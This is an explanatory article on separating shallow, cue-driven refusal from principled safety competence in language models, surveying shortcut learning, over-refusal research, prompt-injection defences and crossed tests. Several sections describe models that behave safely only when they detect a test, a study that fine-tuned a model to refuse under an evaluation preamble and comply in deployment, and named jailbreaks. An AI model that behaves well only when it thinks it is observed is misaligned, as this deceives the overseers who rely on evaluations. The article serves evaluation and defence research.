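# Telling shallow mimicry of safe behavior from principled competence during training

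## Two ways to behave safely, and why a safety score does not separate them

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. In pretraining, developers fit the model to a very large body of text, which leaves it with no settled habit of helping or declining. Post-training turns the model into an assistant, usually by combining three methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the better answer in a pair and lowers that of the worse. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. During training, developers save copies, called checkpoints, of the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

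Part of post-training aims to make a model behave safely. The form of safe behavior most users encounter is refusal, such as when the assistant declines to help with a weapon or a fraud. To measure how well a checkpoint does this, an evaluator runs it on a benchmark, a fixed set of harmful and harmless prompts, and calculates the share it handles correctly. Refusing a harmless prompt is also a mistake, called over-refusal.

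A model can get a high safety score in two quite different ways. It may track the features that make a request harmful, such as what the answer would enable and for whom. This is principled competence, and it holds when the wording changes. Or the model may rely on surface cues, such as a word, a format or a sign of a test, that went with the safe answer in training but do not make that answer right. A decision rule built on these cues is a shortcut. Safe behavior that rests on shortcuts is shallow mimicry, and it lasts only while the cues still go with the safe answer.

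### A worked case

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests using 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful. Most of the harmful prompts happen to contain the trigger phrase "step-by-step instructions for".

| | Phrase present | Phrase absent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 490 | 10 |
| Harmless | 5 | 495 |

A rule that checks only for the phrase refuses 495 prompts, 490 of them correctly, and answers the other 505, 495 of them correctly. That makes 985 correct decisions in 1,000, or 98.5%. A rule that judged harm perfectly would score 100%, but it would differ from the phrase rule on only 15 prompts, so only those prompts can lead training to favor one over the other. Judging harm is also difficult, and a rule that attempts it but errs on 2% of prompts scores 98%, which is lower than the phrase rule's score.

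Testing on held-out prompts does not help much, because they come from the same source and contain the same pattern. The phrase rule fails more often when the mix of requests changes. Suppose only half of real users' harmful requests contain the phrase, and a tenth of their harmless ones do. The rule would then handle 70% of a balanced set correctly and let through half of the harmful requests.

More generally, two policies (a policy is a rule that determines what the model does from what it sees) that agree on everything a test covers will get the same score on that test, however much they differ elsewhere. In the invented case, the phrase rule and a perfect judge of harm disagree on 1.5% of prompts, so a large enough sample would show a difference. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the sample size needed. If a behavior appears on a share ε of test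 prompts, an evaluator needs about ln(1/η)/ε prompts to see it at least once with probability 1 − η. For a 95% chance, that is about 200 prompts when ε = 1.5%, and about 30,000 when the behavior appears once in 10,000 prompts. The formula assumes that the evaluator draws prompts independently and recognizes the behavior on sight. The second condition is harder to meet here, because an evaluator who runs 200 prompts on the phrase rule should expect three errors, which would look like the ordinary slips of a good model.

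### Shortcut learning before chatbots

Machine-learning researchers first met this problem in simpler systems. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) grouped many apparently unrelated failures under one name and demonstrated the mechanism with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. A small network learned to sort new pictures of the same kind very well, but it did no better than random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to sort by position. At least three rules fitted the training pictures (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and nothing in the data favored the one the experimenters intended.

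They define a shortcut as a solution that passes tests on data distributed like the training data but fails on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which differ systematically from the training data, for example in where the shapes sit. The intended solution passes both kinds of test. Test data of the first kind are called independent and identically distributed with the training data, and researchers get them by splitting one collection at random into a training set and a test set. Which shortcut a network takes depends on the network as well as the data. A convolutional network processes every region of a picture in the same way, so it could not have used position in the star and moon task.

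Animals can show the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues retell an anecdote about rats that seemed to distinguish subtle colors on the walls of a maze, which was surprising given their eyesight. The rats were smelling the paint, and they could no longer tell the colors apart once the experimenters controlled for odor.

A shortcut can account for much of a good score, as a medical example shows. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the scans from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained on scans from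 both hospitals scored 0.931 on new scans from those hospitals and 0.815 on scans from Indiana. A rule that ranked patients by hospital alone scored 0.861. A network could also identify the source hospital of more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH scans.

Two further results support this explanation. The joint model scored only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, so much of the 0.931 came from telling the hospitals apart. The researchers also built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. A roughly tenfold gap improved scores at the familiar hospitals but not at Indiana. The Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the 0.815 is imprecise, and the researchers could not rule out other differences between sites.

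Shortcuts also arise when a system learns to pursue a goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged competently and ran to the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin. The researchers distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which an agent in an unfamiliar setting does nothing sensible. An unsafe model is more worrying if it stays capable, as this agent did.

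Raw success rates can make this failure look like partial success. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies in the way, and better dodging could account for the difference. A safety score should likewise be compared with the score that the best available shortcut would get, which is at least 98.5% for the 1,000 invented prompts.

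Langosco and colleagues found that the agent became much better at pursuing the coin when it was placed at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to seek it anywhere. In a companion experiment, an agent that had to find cheese in a maze kept heading for the usual corner until the cheese's position varied over quite a large area. So the 15 exceptions in the invented training set may or may not be enough to teach a model about harm. Counting them shows that the model could have learned a shortcut, but only tests of the checkpoint can show whether it did.

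### Performance, competence and the facsimile problem

Philosophers who study the ethics of language models draw a closely related distinction, which Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities set out in *Nature* in 2026. According to the UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of a co-author's university, moral performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The group gives several reasons why performance is weak evidence of competence. Models have been trained on the standard test questions and commentary on them. They have also given opposite answers to the same question when its format changed from multiple choice to a short open reply. A good test must also check whether a model's answer about the acceptability of a lie depends on relevant details, such as whether the lie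 concerns a surprise party, rather than irrelevant ones, such as the day of the week.

Haas and colleagues call this difficulty the facsimile problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) describes it this way: a model may imitate the surface form of moral reasoning with no stable commitments underneath. The problem applies to explanations as well as verdicts, because SFT can teach a model to produce a thoughtful paragraph about potential victims along with the refusal.

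Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, explain the gap with an analogy to arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would reproduce their errors too, and nobody would say it knew arithmetic. In their first experiment, 590 people compared answers to short published dilemmas, and all six models did at least as well as laypeople. The team then wrote new scenarios that mixed the morally relevant facts with irrelevant detail, and several of the models were significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant facts. The six models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the results are too old to measure what current models can do, but they still show that a test can remove the hard part of the task by selecting the relevant facts in advance.

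Libert and colleagues define competence by two properties that an evaluator can check without settling any moral theory. A model's verdict should stay the same while every morally relevant feature stays the same, and it should be able to change when one of those features changes. The researchers tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on three scripted dilemmas. In one, an agent detects a chemical leak while under orders to wait for legal review. Each dilemma had five paraphrases with identical facts. Rewording alone shifted the rate at which a model took a given action by up to 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine models had at least one shift above 50 points. Steadiness in one dilemma did not predict steadiness in another. For example, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.98 out of 1 for competence on the leak and 0.35 on a question about a bank's data policy.

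Those numbers come from dilemmas in which both options are defensible, and a model with no firm preference is easy to sway. Models could well behave more consistently when asked for plainly harmful help. Lazar, one of the philosophers behind the 2025 experiments, now argues in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that current models are much closer to some aspects of moral competence than most people believe, and probably better at moral reasoning than the median human.

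### What finite testing cannot identify

One might hope that enough testing would settle the matter. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a formal argument that it cannot, provided that certain assumptions hold. Write h for the conversation so far and z for any information available to the model that correlates with being under test, such as a safety preamble or the style of the prompts. A policy π(a | h, z) gives the probability of each response a. The theorem has three assumptions:

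- The evaluator observes behavior on only a finite set of conversations.
- The class of possible policies includes some that respond to z.
- Two different policies exist that coincide on everything the evaluator observes and diverge elsewhere.

The probability of any test transcript is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's inputs and the model's responses, averaged over the signs that occur in testing. The input probabilities do not depend on which policy is running, and the response probabilities are the same under both policies by assumption. Any set of transcripts therefore has the same probability under both policies, so no method of scoring transcripts can tell the policies apart better than chance.

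A simulation illustrates this. Agents cross a 10 × 10 grid containing lava, and in the test layouts guardrails always surround the bridge. One agent avoids lava everywhere. Another takes the safe path when it sees many guardrails and a risky shortcut otherwise. Over 100,000 runs under test conditions, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In a simulated deployment where guardrails appeared in half of the layouts, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

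The argument rests mostly on its third assumption, which comes close to stating the conclusion. The substantive question is whether training real models produces such pairs. An obvious objection is that training favors simple solutions, and a policy with a special branch for tests is not simple. Santos-Grueiro responds by fine-tuning a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on about 1,500 examples to output a "refuse" label when a preamble announces an evaluation and a "comply" label when it announces deployment. The model followed this scheme on every new prompt. This shows that ordinary SFT can reach such a policy, but not that ordinary post-training tends to, because the training examples explicitly taught the switch.

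Evaluators can weaken the second assumption by making tests more like real use, because a model can behave differently in tests only to the extent that what it observes differs. Santos-Grueiro derives a bound on this difference. If I is the mutual information between what the model observes and whether it is under test (a measure of how much one reveals about the other), the total variation distance between its behavior in the two settings is at most √(2I). When I is 0.01 nats, the model's rate of any given behavior can differ by up to 14 percentage points between the settings, and when I is zero it cannot differ at all. Simulating deployment reduces I but does not eliminate it. In experiments on GPT-5.2, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that simulated deployments aroused suspicion of a test at rates within 2.6 times those of real traffic on all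 three of its measures, whereas traditional evaluations were much easier to identify.

Averaging scores across contexts creates a related problem that is easier to fix. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes one policy that is always safe in test-like contexts and never safe in deployment-like ones, and another that is safe half the time in every context. Both score one half when averaged over an equal mixture of the two kinds of context. An evaluator with access to both kinds can distinguish the policies by reporting a separate score for each kind, but cannot do this for contexts they never see.

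Passing a behavioral test rules out every policy that would have failed it. The evaluator's task is then to narrow down the remaining policies, using tests on which they behave differently or evidence from inside the model. Santos-Grueiro does not conclude that behavioral tests are useless or that compliant models are deceptive.

### When is a bundle of shortcuts good enough?

A skeptic may doubt that the distinction is real. Suppose the phrase rule gains a second phrase, then a third, then an exception for novelists, and so on for a few million steps. The skeptic would argue that the collection of rules becomes competence at some point, and that people are no different, since most of them avoid doing harm by habit and rule of thumb.

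*Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) supports the comparison with people but draws the opposite conclusion from it. The paper likens the dispositions that preference training reinforces to human moral heuristics, which work well in common cases and fail in unusual ones. Developers fine-tuned ChatGPT against two well-known jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training), the "Grandmother" and "Developer Mode" attacks, and neither works any longer. The paper objects that each fix covers only the attack it was made for, so the next prompt that cleverly sets helpfulness against harmlessness still gets through.

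The objection is partly right, because competence requires neither explicit deliberation nor a single mechanism. Lazar notes that someone may be terrible at understanding reasons and still be disposed to do the right thing. Competence depends instead on the range of situations in which the behavior holds, and on what the behavior responds to within that range. If a bundle of rules produces the same decision under every rewording that leaves the harm unchanged, and a different decision when the harm changes, then it tracks harm, and calling it a trick adds nothing. An evaluator can then describe a checkpoint with a statement such as "refuses requests for malware in English, across paraphrase and role-play, and helps with the harmless look-alikes", which a reader can check and extend.

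This standard is hard for a bundle to meet in practice. Lazar points out that AI agents, which act through software on a user's behalf, face far more combinations of circumstances than any list of rules can anticipate. A bundle that grows by adding responses falls behind as the range of situations grows. Libert and colleagues leave open whether the instability they measured is error around an underlying policy, which better training could reduce, or whether there is no underlying policy, only responses to surface form.

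### Shallow models and strategic models

So far the alternative to competence has been a shallow model, which fails to track harm. Another alternative is a strategic model, which represents harm accurately but acts on that information only when it expects to be observed or to gain some advantage. Lazar distinguishes analytical competence, the ability to recognize and understand reasons, from practical competence, the disposition to act on them. The shallow model lacks analytical competence about the requests it mishandles, while the strategic model has analytical competence but lacks practical competence.

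They fail in different places:

| Situation | Competent | Shallow | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary benchmark prompt | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Harmful prompt without the usual cue, in an obvious test | Refuses | Often complies | Refuses |
| Harmless prompt with the cue, in an obvious test | Helps | Often refuses | Helps |
| Harmful prompt, no sign of a test | Refuses | Depends on the cue | May comply |

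Crossed tests, which vary cue and harm independently, therefore expose the shallow model, but the strategic one may pass them perfectly. Evidence that a model represents harm internally does not rule out the strategic model either, since it also represents harm. Detecting the strategic model requires separate tests that vary whether the model has reason to think anyone is watching, or what it has reason to think its grader rewards. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reviews two findings that support using such tests. Frontier models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use better than chance, although the best of them did worse than a simple human baseline, and removing a model's reasoning about being tested can increase its covert actions.

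A model whose safe behavior depends on signs of a test is not necessarily acting strategically. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes fragility, where a model has overfitted to regularities of the evaluation, from strategic dependence, where it uses those regularities to serve different objectives in different settings. The two look the same within the evaluation. When he reworded the preambles for his own fine-tuned model but kept their meaning, the model chose the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases and produced no valid label in about two thirds of the cases. It had learned the preambles' wording rather than their meaning. An evaluator who finds that safe behavior disappears along with the signs of a test can run the same check by announcing the test in new words. A strategic model should still recognize the test and behave well, while a model that learned the old wording as a cue should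 not.

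## Finding the surface cues that training offers

Before running any tests, an evaluator can examine the prompts and answers used to train the model and list candidate surface cues. Each cue is a hypothesis about what the model may have learned, which the evaluator can test by varying that cue.

### Starting with word counts

The search that takes the least effort uses a classifier that cannot understand requests. The evaluator labels each training prompt "refuse" or "answer" according to its training response, then fits a logistic regression to counts of words and short phrases. TF-IDF, the usual weighting for these counts, gives less weight to words that are common across the prompts. The classifier's accuracy shows how well vocabulary alone predicts refusal, and its largest weights show which words and phrases affect the prediction most. In the invented set of 1,000 prompts, a regression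 on the trigger phrase alone would give it a weight of ln[(490 × 495)/(5 × 10)], or about 8.5, which means the phrase multiplies the odds of refusal by about 4,850.

Vocabulary alone is often enough to detect harmful text fairly well. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that TF-IDF classifiers reached an AUC of 0.90 to 0.98 at detecting toxic text and jailbreaks. They did worse on sentiment (0.83), where meaning depends on combinations such as "not bad". A high score doesn't necessarily mean a dataset is flawed, because harmful requests do contain harmful words. The evaluator still has to check by hand whether each of the strongest features changes what an answer would enable.

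*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) examined the weights of a classifier meant to recognize harmful outputs and found that the strongest features reflected a tutorial-like writing style that harmless answers share. *Intent Laundering* (2026) counted words and phrases in safety datasets and found that openly negative words such as "steal" were unusually common. Some recurring phrases consisted entirely of neutral words. The datasets also contained more near-duplicates than a set of school mathematics problems, so a random split is likely to put close copies of training prompts in the test set.

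The source of a prompt can also be a cue, as the hospital was for the pneumonia network. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a classifier using a language model's internal features identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Most of the shortcuts that the study traced to particular datasets came from datasets with only harmful or only harmless prompts. Any quirk of formatting or phrasing in such a dataset predicts the label.

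Developers can also use the classifier to remove cues. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) started with 161,430 harmful prompts and repeatedly kept the half that a TF-IDF classifier could least easily distinguish from harmless ones. After it also removed duplicates and infeasible requests, 13,527 prompts remained. This filter reduces cues from vocabulary but not from layout or long-range word order. The same classifier can later serve as a control for probes, which can also learn "instructional patterns and trigger words rather than semantic harmfulness" (*False Sense of Security*, 2025).

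### Removing the harm and keeping the rest

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) rewrites harmful training prompts to separate the harmful part from its surroundings, which a word count cannot do. It defines a refusal trigger as what remains of a harmful training prompt once the signs of harmful intent are removed. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents becomes a request for help opening one legally and securely. GPT-4o lists the harmless events in each prompt and writes a version that keeps all of them. The researchers then submit that version to GPT-4o as a request, and repeat the extraction if GPT-4o refuses.

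They tested the triggers on a version of Llama 3 that had lost its refusal training. The training loss gave weight α to harmful prompts with refusals and 1 − α to harmless prompts with helpful answers. Before training, the model refused 3.6% of the triggers. After SFT with α = 0.2, it refused 71.4%. It also refused 70.6% of paraphrases that kept every element, 64.3% of those that could drop one, and 45.4% of those that could drop several. With α = 1, which removes the harmless examples from the loss, it refused 96.4% of even the loosest paraphrases. That looks more like refusing almost everything than recognizing a cue, so the α = 0.2 results are more informative.

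The researchers also compared activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and gave it ordinary user queries from the Koala benchmark. For each query, they found the 5 to 20 most similar triggers. They measured similarity by the cosine between activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word), averaged over layers 15 and up. The queries the model refused were more similar to the triggers than the queries it answered. This is a correlation, and the refused queries might have sounded more dangerous in general.

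Changing the training data gives stronger evidence. When Xue and colleagues used about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset as the harmless examples, the Llama 3 model refused 57.2% of Koala queries. With 248 harmless examples built from the triggers, it refused 21.1%. However, its compliance with harmful requests on one benchmark rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. The Alpaca-trained model also refused 95.8% of school mathematics problems, compared with 1.0% for the model trained on the trigger-based examples. Those problems have little in common with requests to steal documents, so refusal had evidently spread well beyond what a list of triggers would predict.

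### Why refusal spreads to look-alikes

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain the spread through the arithmetic of a training step. Let z(x) be the scores that a model with weights θ gives to every possible next token after prompt x. A gradient step on a training pair (x, y), with learning rate η, changes the weights by

Δθ = −η ∇z(x)ᵀ G(x, y),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights and G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores. The same change in weights affects every other prompt x′. To first order, its scores move by

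Δz(x′) = ∇z(x′) Δθ = −η K(x′, x) G(x, y), where K(x′, x) = ∇z(x′) ∇z(x)ᵀ.

Each entry of the kernel K is the dot product of two gradients, and it is large when the same weights influence the scores on both prompts. If x is a harmful prompt, y is a refusal, and x′ is a harmless look-alike whose kernel value with x is large, then training the model to refuse x will also tend to raise the probability that it refuses x′.

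The full kernel has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, which makes it too large to compute, so the researchers approximated it. They considered only the first token of the answer, which largely determines whether the model refuses. They summarized the kernel by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and divided that by the norm of K(x′, x′).

They then fine-tuned three small models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. Refusals of harmful prompts and of harmless look-alikes rose together. By the end, the two larger models responded safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts, but the models refused over 20% of the look-alikes. The kernel between harmful prompts and look-alikes, measured on 25 of each, started high and stayed roughly level, so fine-tuning had taught the models to refuse but not to tell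 the two kinds of prompt apart.

Some of the change does not appear in the model's answers. The researchers added up the probabilities that the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, assigned to a fixed list of stock refusals. For a request to describe how a hurricane forms, the total reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training. An evaluator who records only the most likely answer would miss such a rise, because that answer can remain helpful throughout.

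If the kernel is responsible, reducing it should reduce over-refusal. Lu and colleagues added a stage before safety training that pushed the activations of harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes apart, which lowered the kernel between them. On OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that sound harmful, Qwen2.5-7B then complied with 71% of prompts instead of 34%, while its safety score fell from 95% to 94%. Adding look-alikes with helpful answers to the SFT data raised compliance to only 53%. The result fits the account but does not show that the kernel was the cause, because the extra stage also changed the model in other ways. The norm also has no sign, so it measures how strongly two prompts are coupled but not whether the coupling favors refusal.

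The kernel depends on both the model and the data. Two models trained on the same 1,000 refusals can therefore learn different cues if they already differed in which prompts they treated as similar.

### Stock openings in the answers

The way training answers are written can also create cues. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split safety answers into a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale that explains what is wrong. They fine-tuned four pretrained models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, changing only the form of the safety answers. The results for Llama-3.1-8B show the pattern on XSTest, which contains harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about killing a computer process, and on MaliciousInstruct, which contains harmful prompts.

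| Form of the safety answers in training | Complies with harmless XSTest prompts | Complies with MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then rationale | 39% | 2% |
| Rationale, then stock refusal | 60% | 4% |
| Stock refusal alone | 48% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 44% | 4% |
| One of 15 varied refusals, then rationale | 55% | 2% |
| Rationale alone | 71% | 6% |
| Rationale alone, naming the requested action | 80% | 5% |

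The polite opening did almost as much damage as the refusal, although it has nothing to do with safety, so repetition itself seems to be part of the problem. One plausible reason is that a fixed opening turns the first few words of the answer into a yes-or-no decision, which the model can make from one alarming word in the prompt. A rationale that names the requested action is harder to produce from that word alone. This explanation fits what the researchers found when they examined which words most influenced the model on 79 harmless XSTest prompts. Isolated risky words dominated in 48 of the prompts after training with stock refusals, but in none after training on rationales alone.

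Kim and Kim also tested whether the opening ties refusal to particular words. They chose five keywords (drug, kill, money, steal and shoot) and trained a separate model for each. A model's training answers began with the stock refusal only when the prompt contained its keyword, as about 51 of the 256 prompts did. They then gave each model 50 harmless queries per keyword. On "shoot" queries, compliance was 72% for the "shoot" model and 88% for the model trained on rationales alone. On "money" queries, compliance was 36% for the "money" model and 60% for the rationale-only model, but it was also down to 42% for the other four keyword models, so only 6 points of the drop are specific to the keyword. Measured this way, the keyword-specific effect ranges from 6 to about 17 points across the five words. The effect is modest and rests on few queries, but it is in the same direction for all five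 words, and the experimenters controlled the cue.

### Positions and trigger words in prompt-injection defenses

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, such as a web page it retrieves. Developers defend against it by fine-tuning models on labeled attacks. The attack examples tend to look alike, and the malicious instruction often comes late in the prompt. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested what two such defenses, StruQ and SecAlign, had taught Llama 3 and Mistral models.

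The clearest result is that defended models refused a harmless question more often when it came second in a prompt. The researchers put two harmless exam questions in each prompt and scored the answers separately. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 3 with StruQ refused 6% of first questions and 90% of second ones, while the undefended model refused 0.5% and 4%. Mistral with SecAlign refused 1.1% of first questions and 89.6% of second ones. The effect was much smaller in some other cases. For example, Llama 3 with StruQ refused 13.3% of second questions on a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. In prompts with five questions, a defended Mistral model refused more often the later a question came.

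The evidence on trigger words is weaker than the paper's headline figure of a 50% increase in false refusals. That figure comes from LakeraGuard, a separate filter that screens prompts before they reach a model. It rejected 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5% of 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks. These are different prompts, so the words may not explain the whole gap. Deleting the trigger words from the 113 prompts lowered LakeraGuard's rejection rate by only 10.9 percentage points. Across five filters, the drop ranged from 0.9 to 30.1 points. The fine-tuned models refused fewer of these prompts even with the trigger words included. Llama 3 with SecAlign refused 15.9% of them, compared with 7.1% before the defense was added.

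Li and colleagues also propose a topic bias, in which defended models treat unfamiliar subjects as suspect. Llama 3's average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 31.6% to 12.8% with StruQ. However, the experiment did not compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones. The defended models also wrote much shorter answers. A general loss of reasoning ability would produce the same fall in accuracy.

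### Styles that go with compliance

The cues so far make a model refuse too much, but others make it comply with harmful requests because they appeared mostly in harmless training examples. Requests for a list, for example, are usually innocent. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) separated the requested style ("create a list of") from the harmful subject in 2,134 harmful queries from seven benchmarks. Of 36 models, 32 gave harmful answers more often when the style was present. In the OLMo family, whose training data are public, the style phrases that increased compliance also overlapped more with the instruction-tuning data.

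This comparison is flawed because a bare subject with no verb is hardly a request, and a model may respond harmlessly for that reason. A training experiment avoids this problem by changing the training data while keeping the test queries the same. After Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned on harmless requests for lists or poems, harmful compliance rose most sharply when the test query matched the training data in style. It made little difference whether the style phrase came first or last. In a larger version with 10,000 examples per style, the rate of harmful answers to matching queries rose by 28 percentage points for lists, 39 for poems and 57 for legal documents.

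Adding safety examples in mixed styles removed the increase for lists but left a 17-point increase for poems. Just 50 safety examples in the matching style removed both increases. An audit should therefore count how often each style appears in harmful training prompts and in harmless ones. A style that never appears with a refusal may be a cue for compliance.

### Auditing preference pairs with interpretability tools

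Word counts and hand-written rewrites find the cues that someone thought to look for. Preference data pose a harder problem, because the chosen and rejected answers in a pair may differ in many ways at once. Training of this kind aims for a policy π* that reweights the starting policy π₀ by the reward r:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β),

where β controls how far the model may move. If the reward is a sum of terms for separate concepts, such as politeness, caution and bold type, each one shifts the model's answers, whether or not the developer intended to reward it.

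Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, search for these concepts before training. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a small number of active features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. In the prompt-based version of their procedure, they group training prompts by their features and look for what distinguishes chosen from rejected answers within each group. This lets them tell a dataset that rewards refusal only on unsafe prompts from one that also rewards it on requests for ordinary advice. In the answer-based version, they start from a concept in the answers and look for the parts of the dataset where the labels favor it.

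Both versions score a group of pairs by taking the mean of u inside the group minus the mean outside it, where uᵢ is how much more strongly a concept appears in the chosen answer of pair i than in the rejected one. Subtracting the outside mean matters because chosen answers may be longer and so activate more features across all pairs. The answer-based version also keeps only the effects that have the same sign in both halves of the data.

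They applied this to Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on it with DPO and measured which features changed in the model's answers. The answer-based predictions explained most of the variation in these changes (R² = 0.9). The prompt-based predictions explained less (R² = 0.58), partly because many prompt groups made up only about 0.1% of the data. The audit found examples that taught compliance with unsafe requests, and as predicted, the model refused fewer harmful requests after DPO. It also refused fewer harmless ones, so the data had made it more compliant in general.

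An audit of one training stage can miss the source of a behavior. Bhalla and colleagues found that Dolci rewarded fan fiction on questionable themes. They filtered out the examples, but DPO still strengthened the behavior to some extent. They found a much larger cluster of similar examples in the SFT data. Of four narrow behaviors that the prompt-based audit had identified, their best intervention produced a statistically reliable reduction in only one, inventing links to sensitive resources.

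Other audits examine the labels. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) searched a well-known helpfulness and harmlessness dataset for pairs whose labels contradict those of similar pairs. Filters that score each pair in isolation missed over 99% of these pairs. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, have a language model record attributes of each prompt and answer, and then derive the preference from fixed rules. Anyone can recompute the label and see which attributes produced it, but the attributes may still be wrong. For example, the labeling model may mark a prompt as dangerous because of one word, and the record would then preserve that surface cue.

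### From an available cue to a cue in use

None of these audits can show that a model relies on a cue that training offered. The same defense can affect models differently. SecAlign made Llama 3 refuse more prompts with trigger words, whereas Mistral with SecAlign refused none of them. The correlation between predicted and actual changes after DPO doesn't show reliance on a cue either, because the researchers measured the changes on prompts from Dolci itself, where a cue and the intended feature may still occur together.

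The audit has to lead to an experiment on the model. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) describes one on guard models, which classify other models' outputs as harmful or not. In one training set, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labeled "unharmful", so refusal language was a perfect cue for that label. The researchers then tested whether the trained guard had learned this cue, and found that it was far more sensitive to refusal phrases than to control text.

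*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) describes a way to screen many candidate words that takes little compute. The method replaces each token of a prompt in turn with a neutral mask and measures how much the log-probability of a fixed refusal changes, which takes L + 1 runs of the model for a prompt of L tokens. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) instead estimates how a training update on a single SFT pair changes a simple formula fitted to the model's refusals. Masking shows that a word affects the decision, but not that the word is a shortcut, because a competent model should also react when "steal" is removed from a request to steal something. To identify a shortcut, an evaluator needs prompts that change the word but keep the harm the same.

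## Building tests in which the cue and the harm come apart

An evaluator can use a crossed test to find out whether a checkpoint relies on a cue. The test measures how often the checkpoint refuses four kinds of prompt: harmful with the cue, harmful without it, harmless with it, and harmless without it. Harmful prompts without the cue and harmless prompts with it reveal most about whether the model responds to the cue or the harm, because the two usually appear together or not at all in training data.

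### Four cells instead of two

Suppose two invented checkpoints refuse at these rates:

| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, cue present | 98% | 97% |
| Harmful, cue absent | 40% | 90% |
| Harmless, cue present | 55% | 8% |
| Harmless, cue absent | 2% | 1% |

In an ordinary benchmark, the harmful prompts contain the cue and the harmless ones do not, so it covers only the first and last rows. On an equal mix of those two rows, both checkpoints make the right decision 98% of the time. On an equal mix of all four, A is right 70% of the time and B 94.5%.

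Two averages summarize the table. Write r(h, c) for the refusal rate, where h is 1 for a harmful prompt and c is 1 when the cue is present. Then

cue effect = ½ {[r(1,1) − r(1,0)] + [r(0,1) − r(0,0)]}

harm effect = ½ {[r(1,1) − r(0,1)] + [r(1,0) − r(0,0)]}.

For A, adding the cue raises refusal by 58 points on harmful prompts and 53 on harmless ones, so the average cue effect is 55.5 points. A refuses harmful prompts more often than harmless ones by 43 points with the cue and 38 without it, so the average harm effect is 40.5 points. For B, the cue effect is 7 points and the harm effect is 89. A perfect judge of harm would have a cue effect of 0 and a harm effect of 100, and a rule that checked only for the cue would have the reverse. A therefore responds to both cue and harm, but more strongly to the cue.

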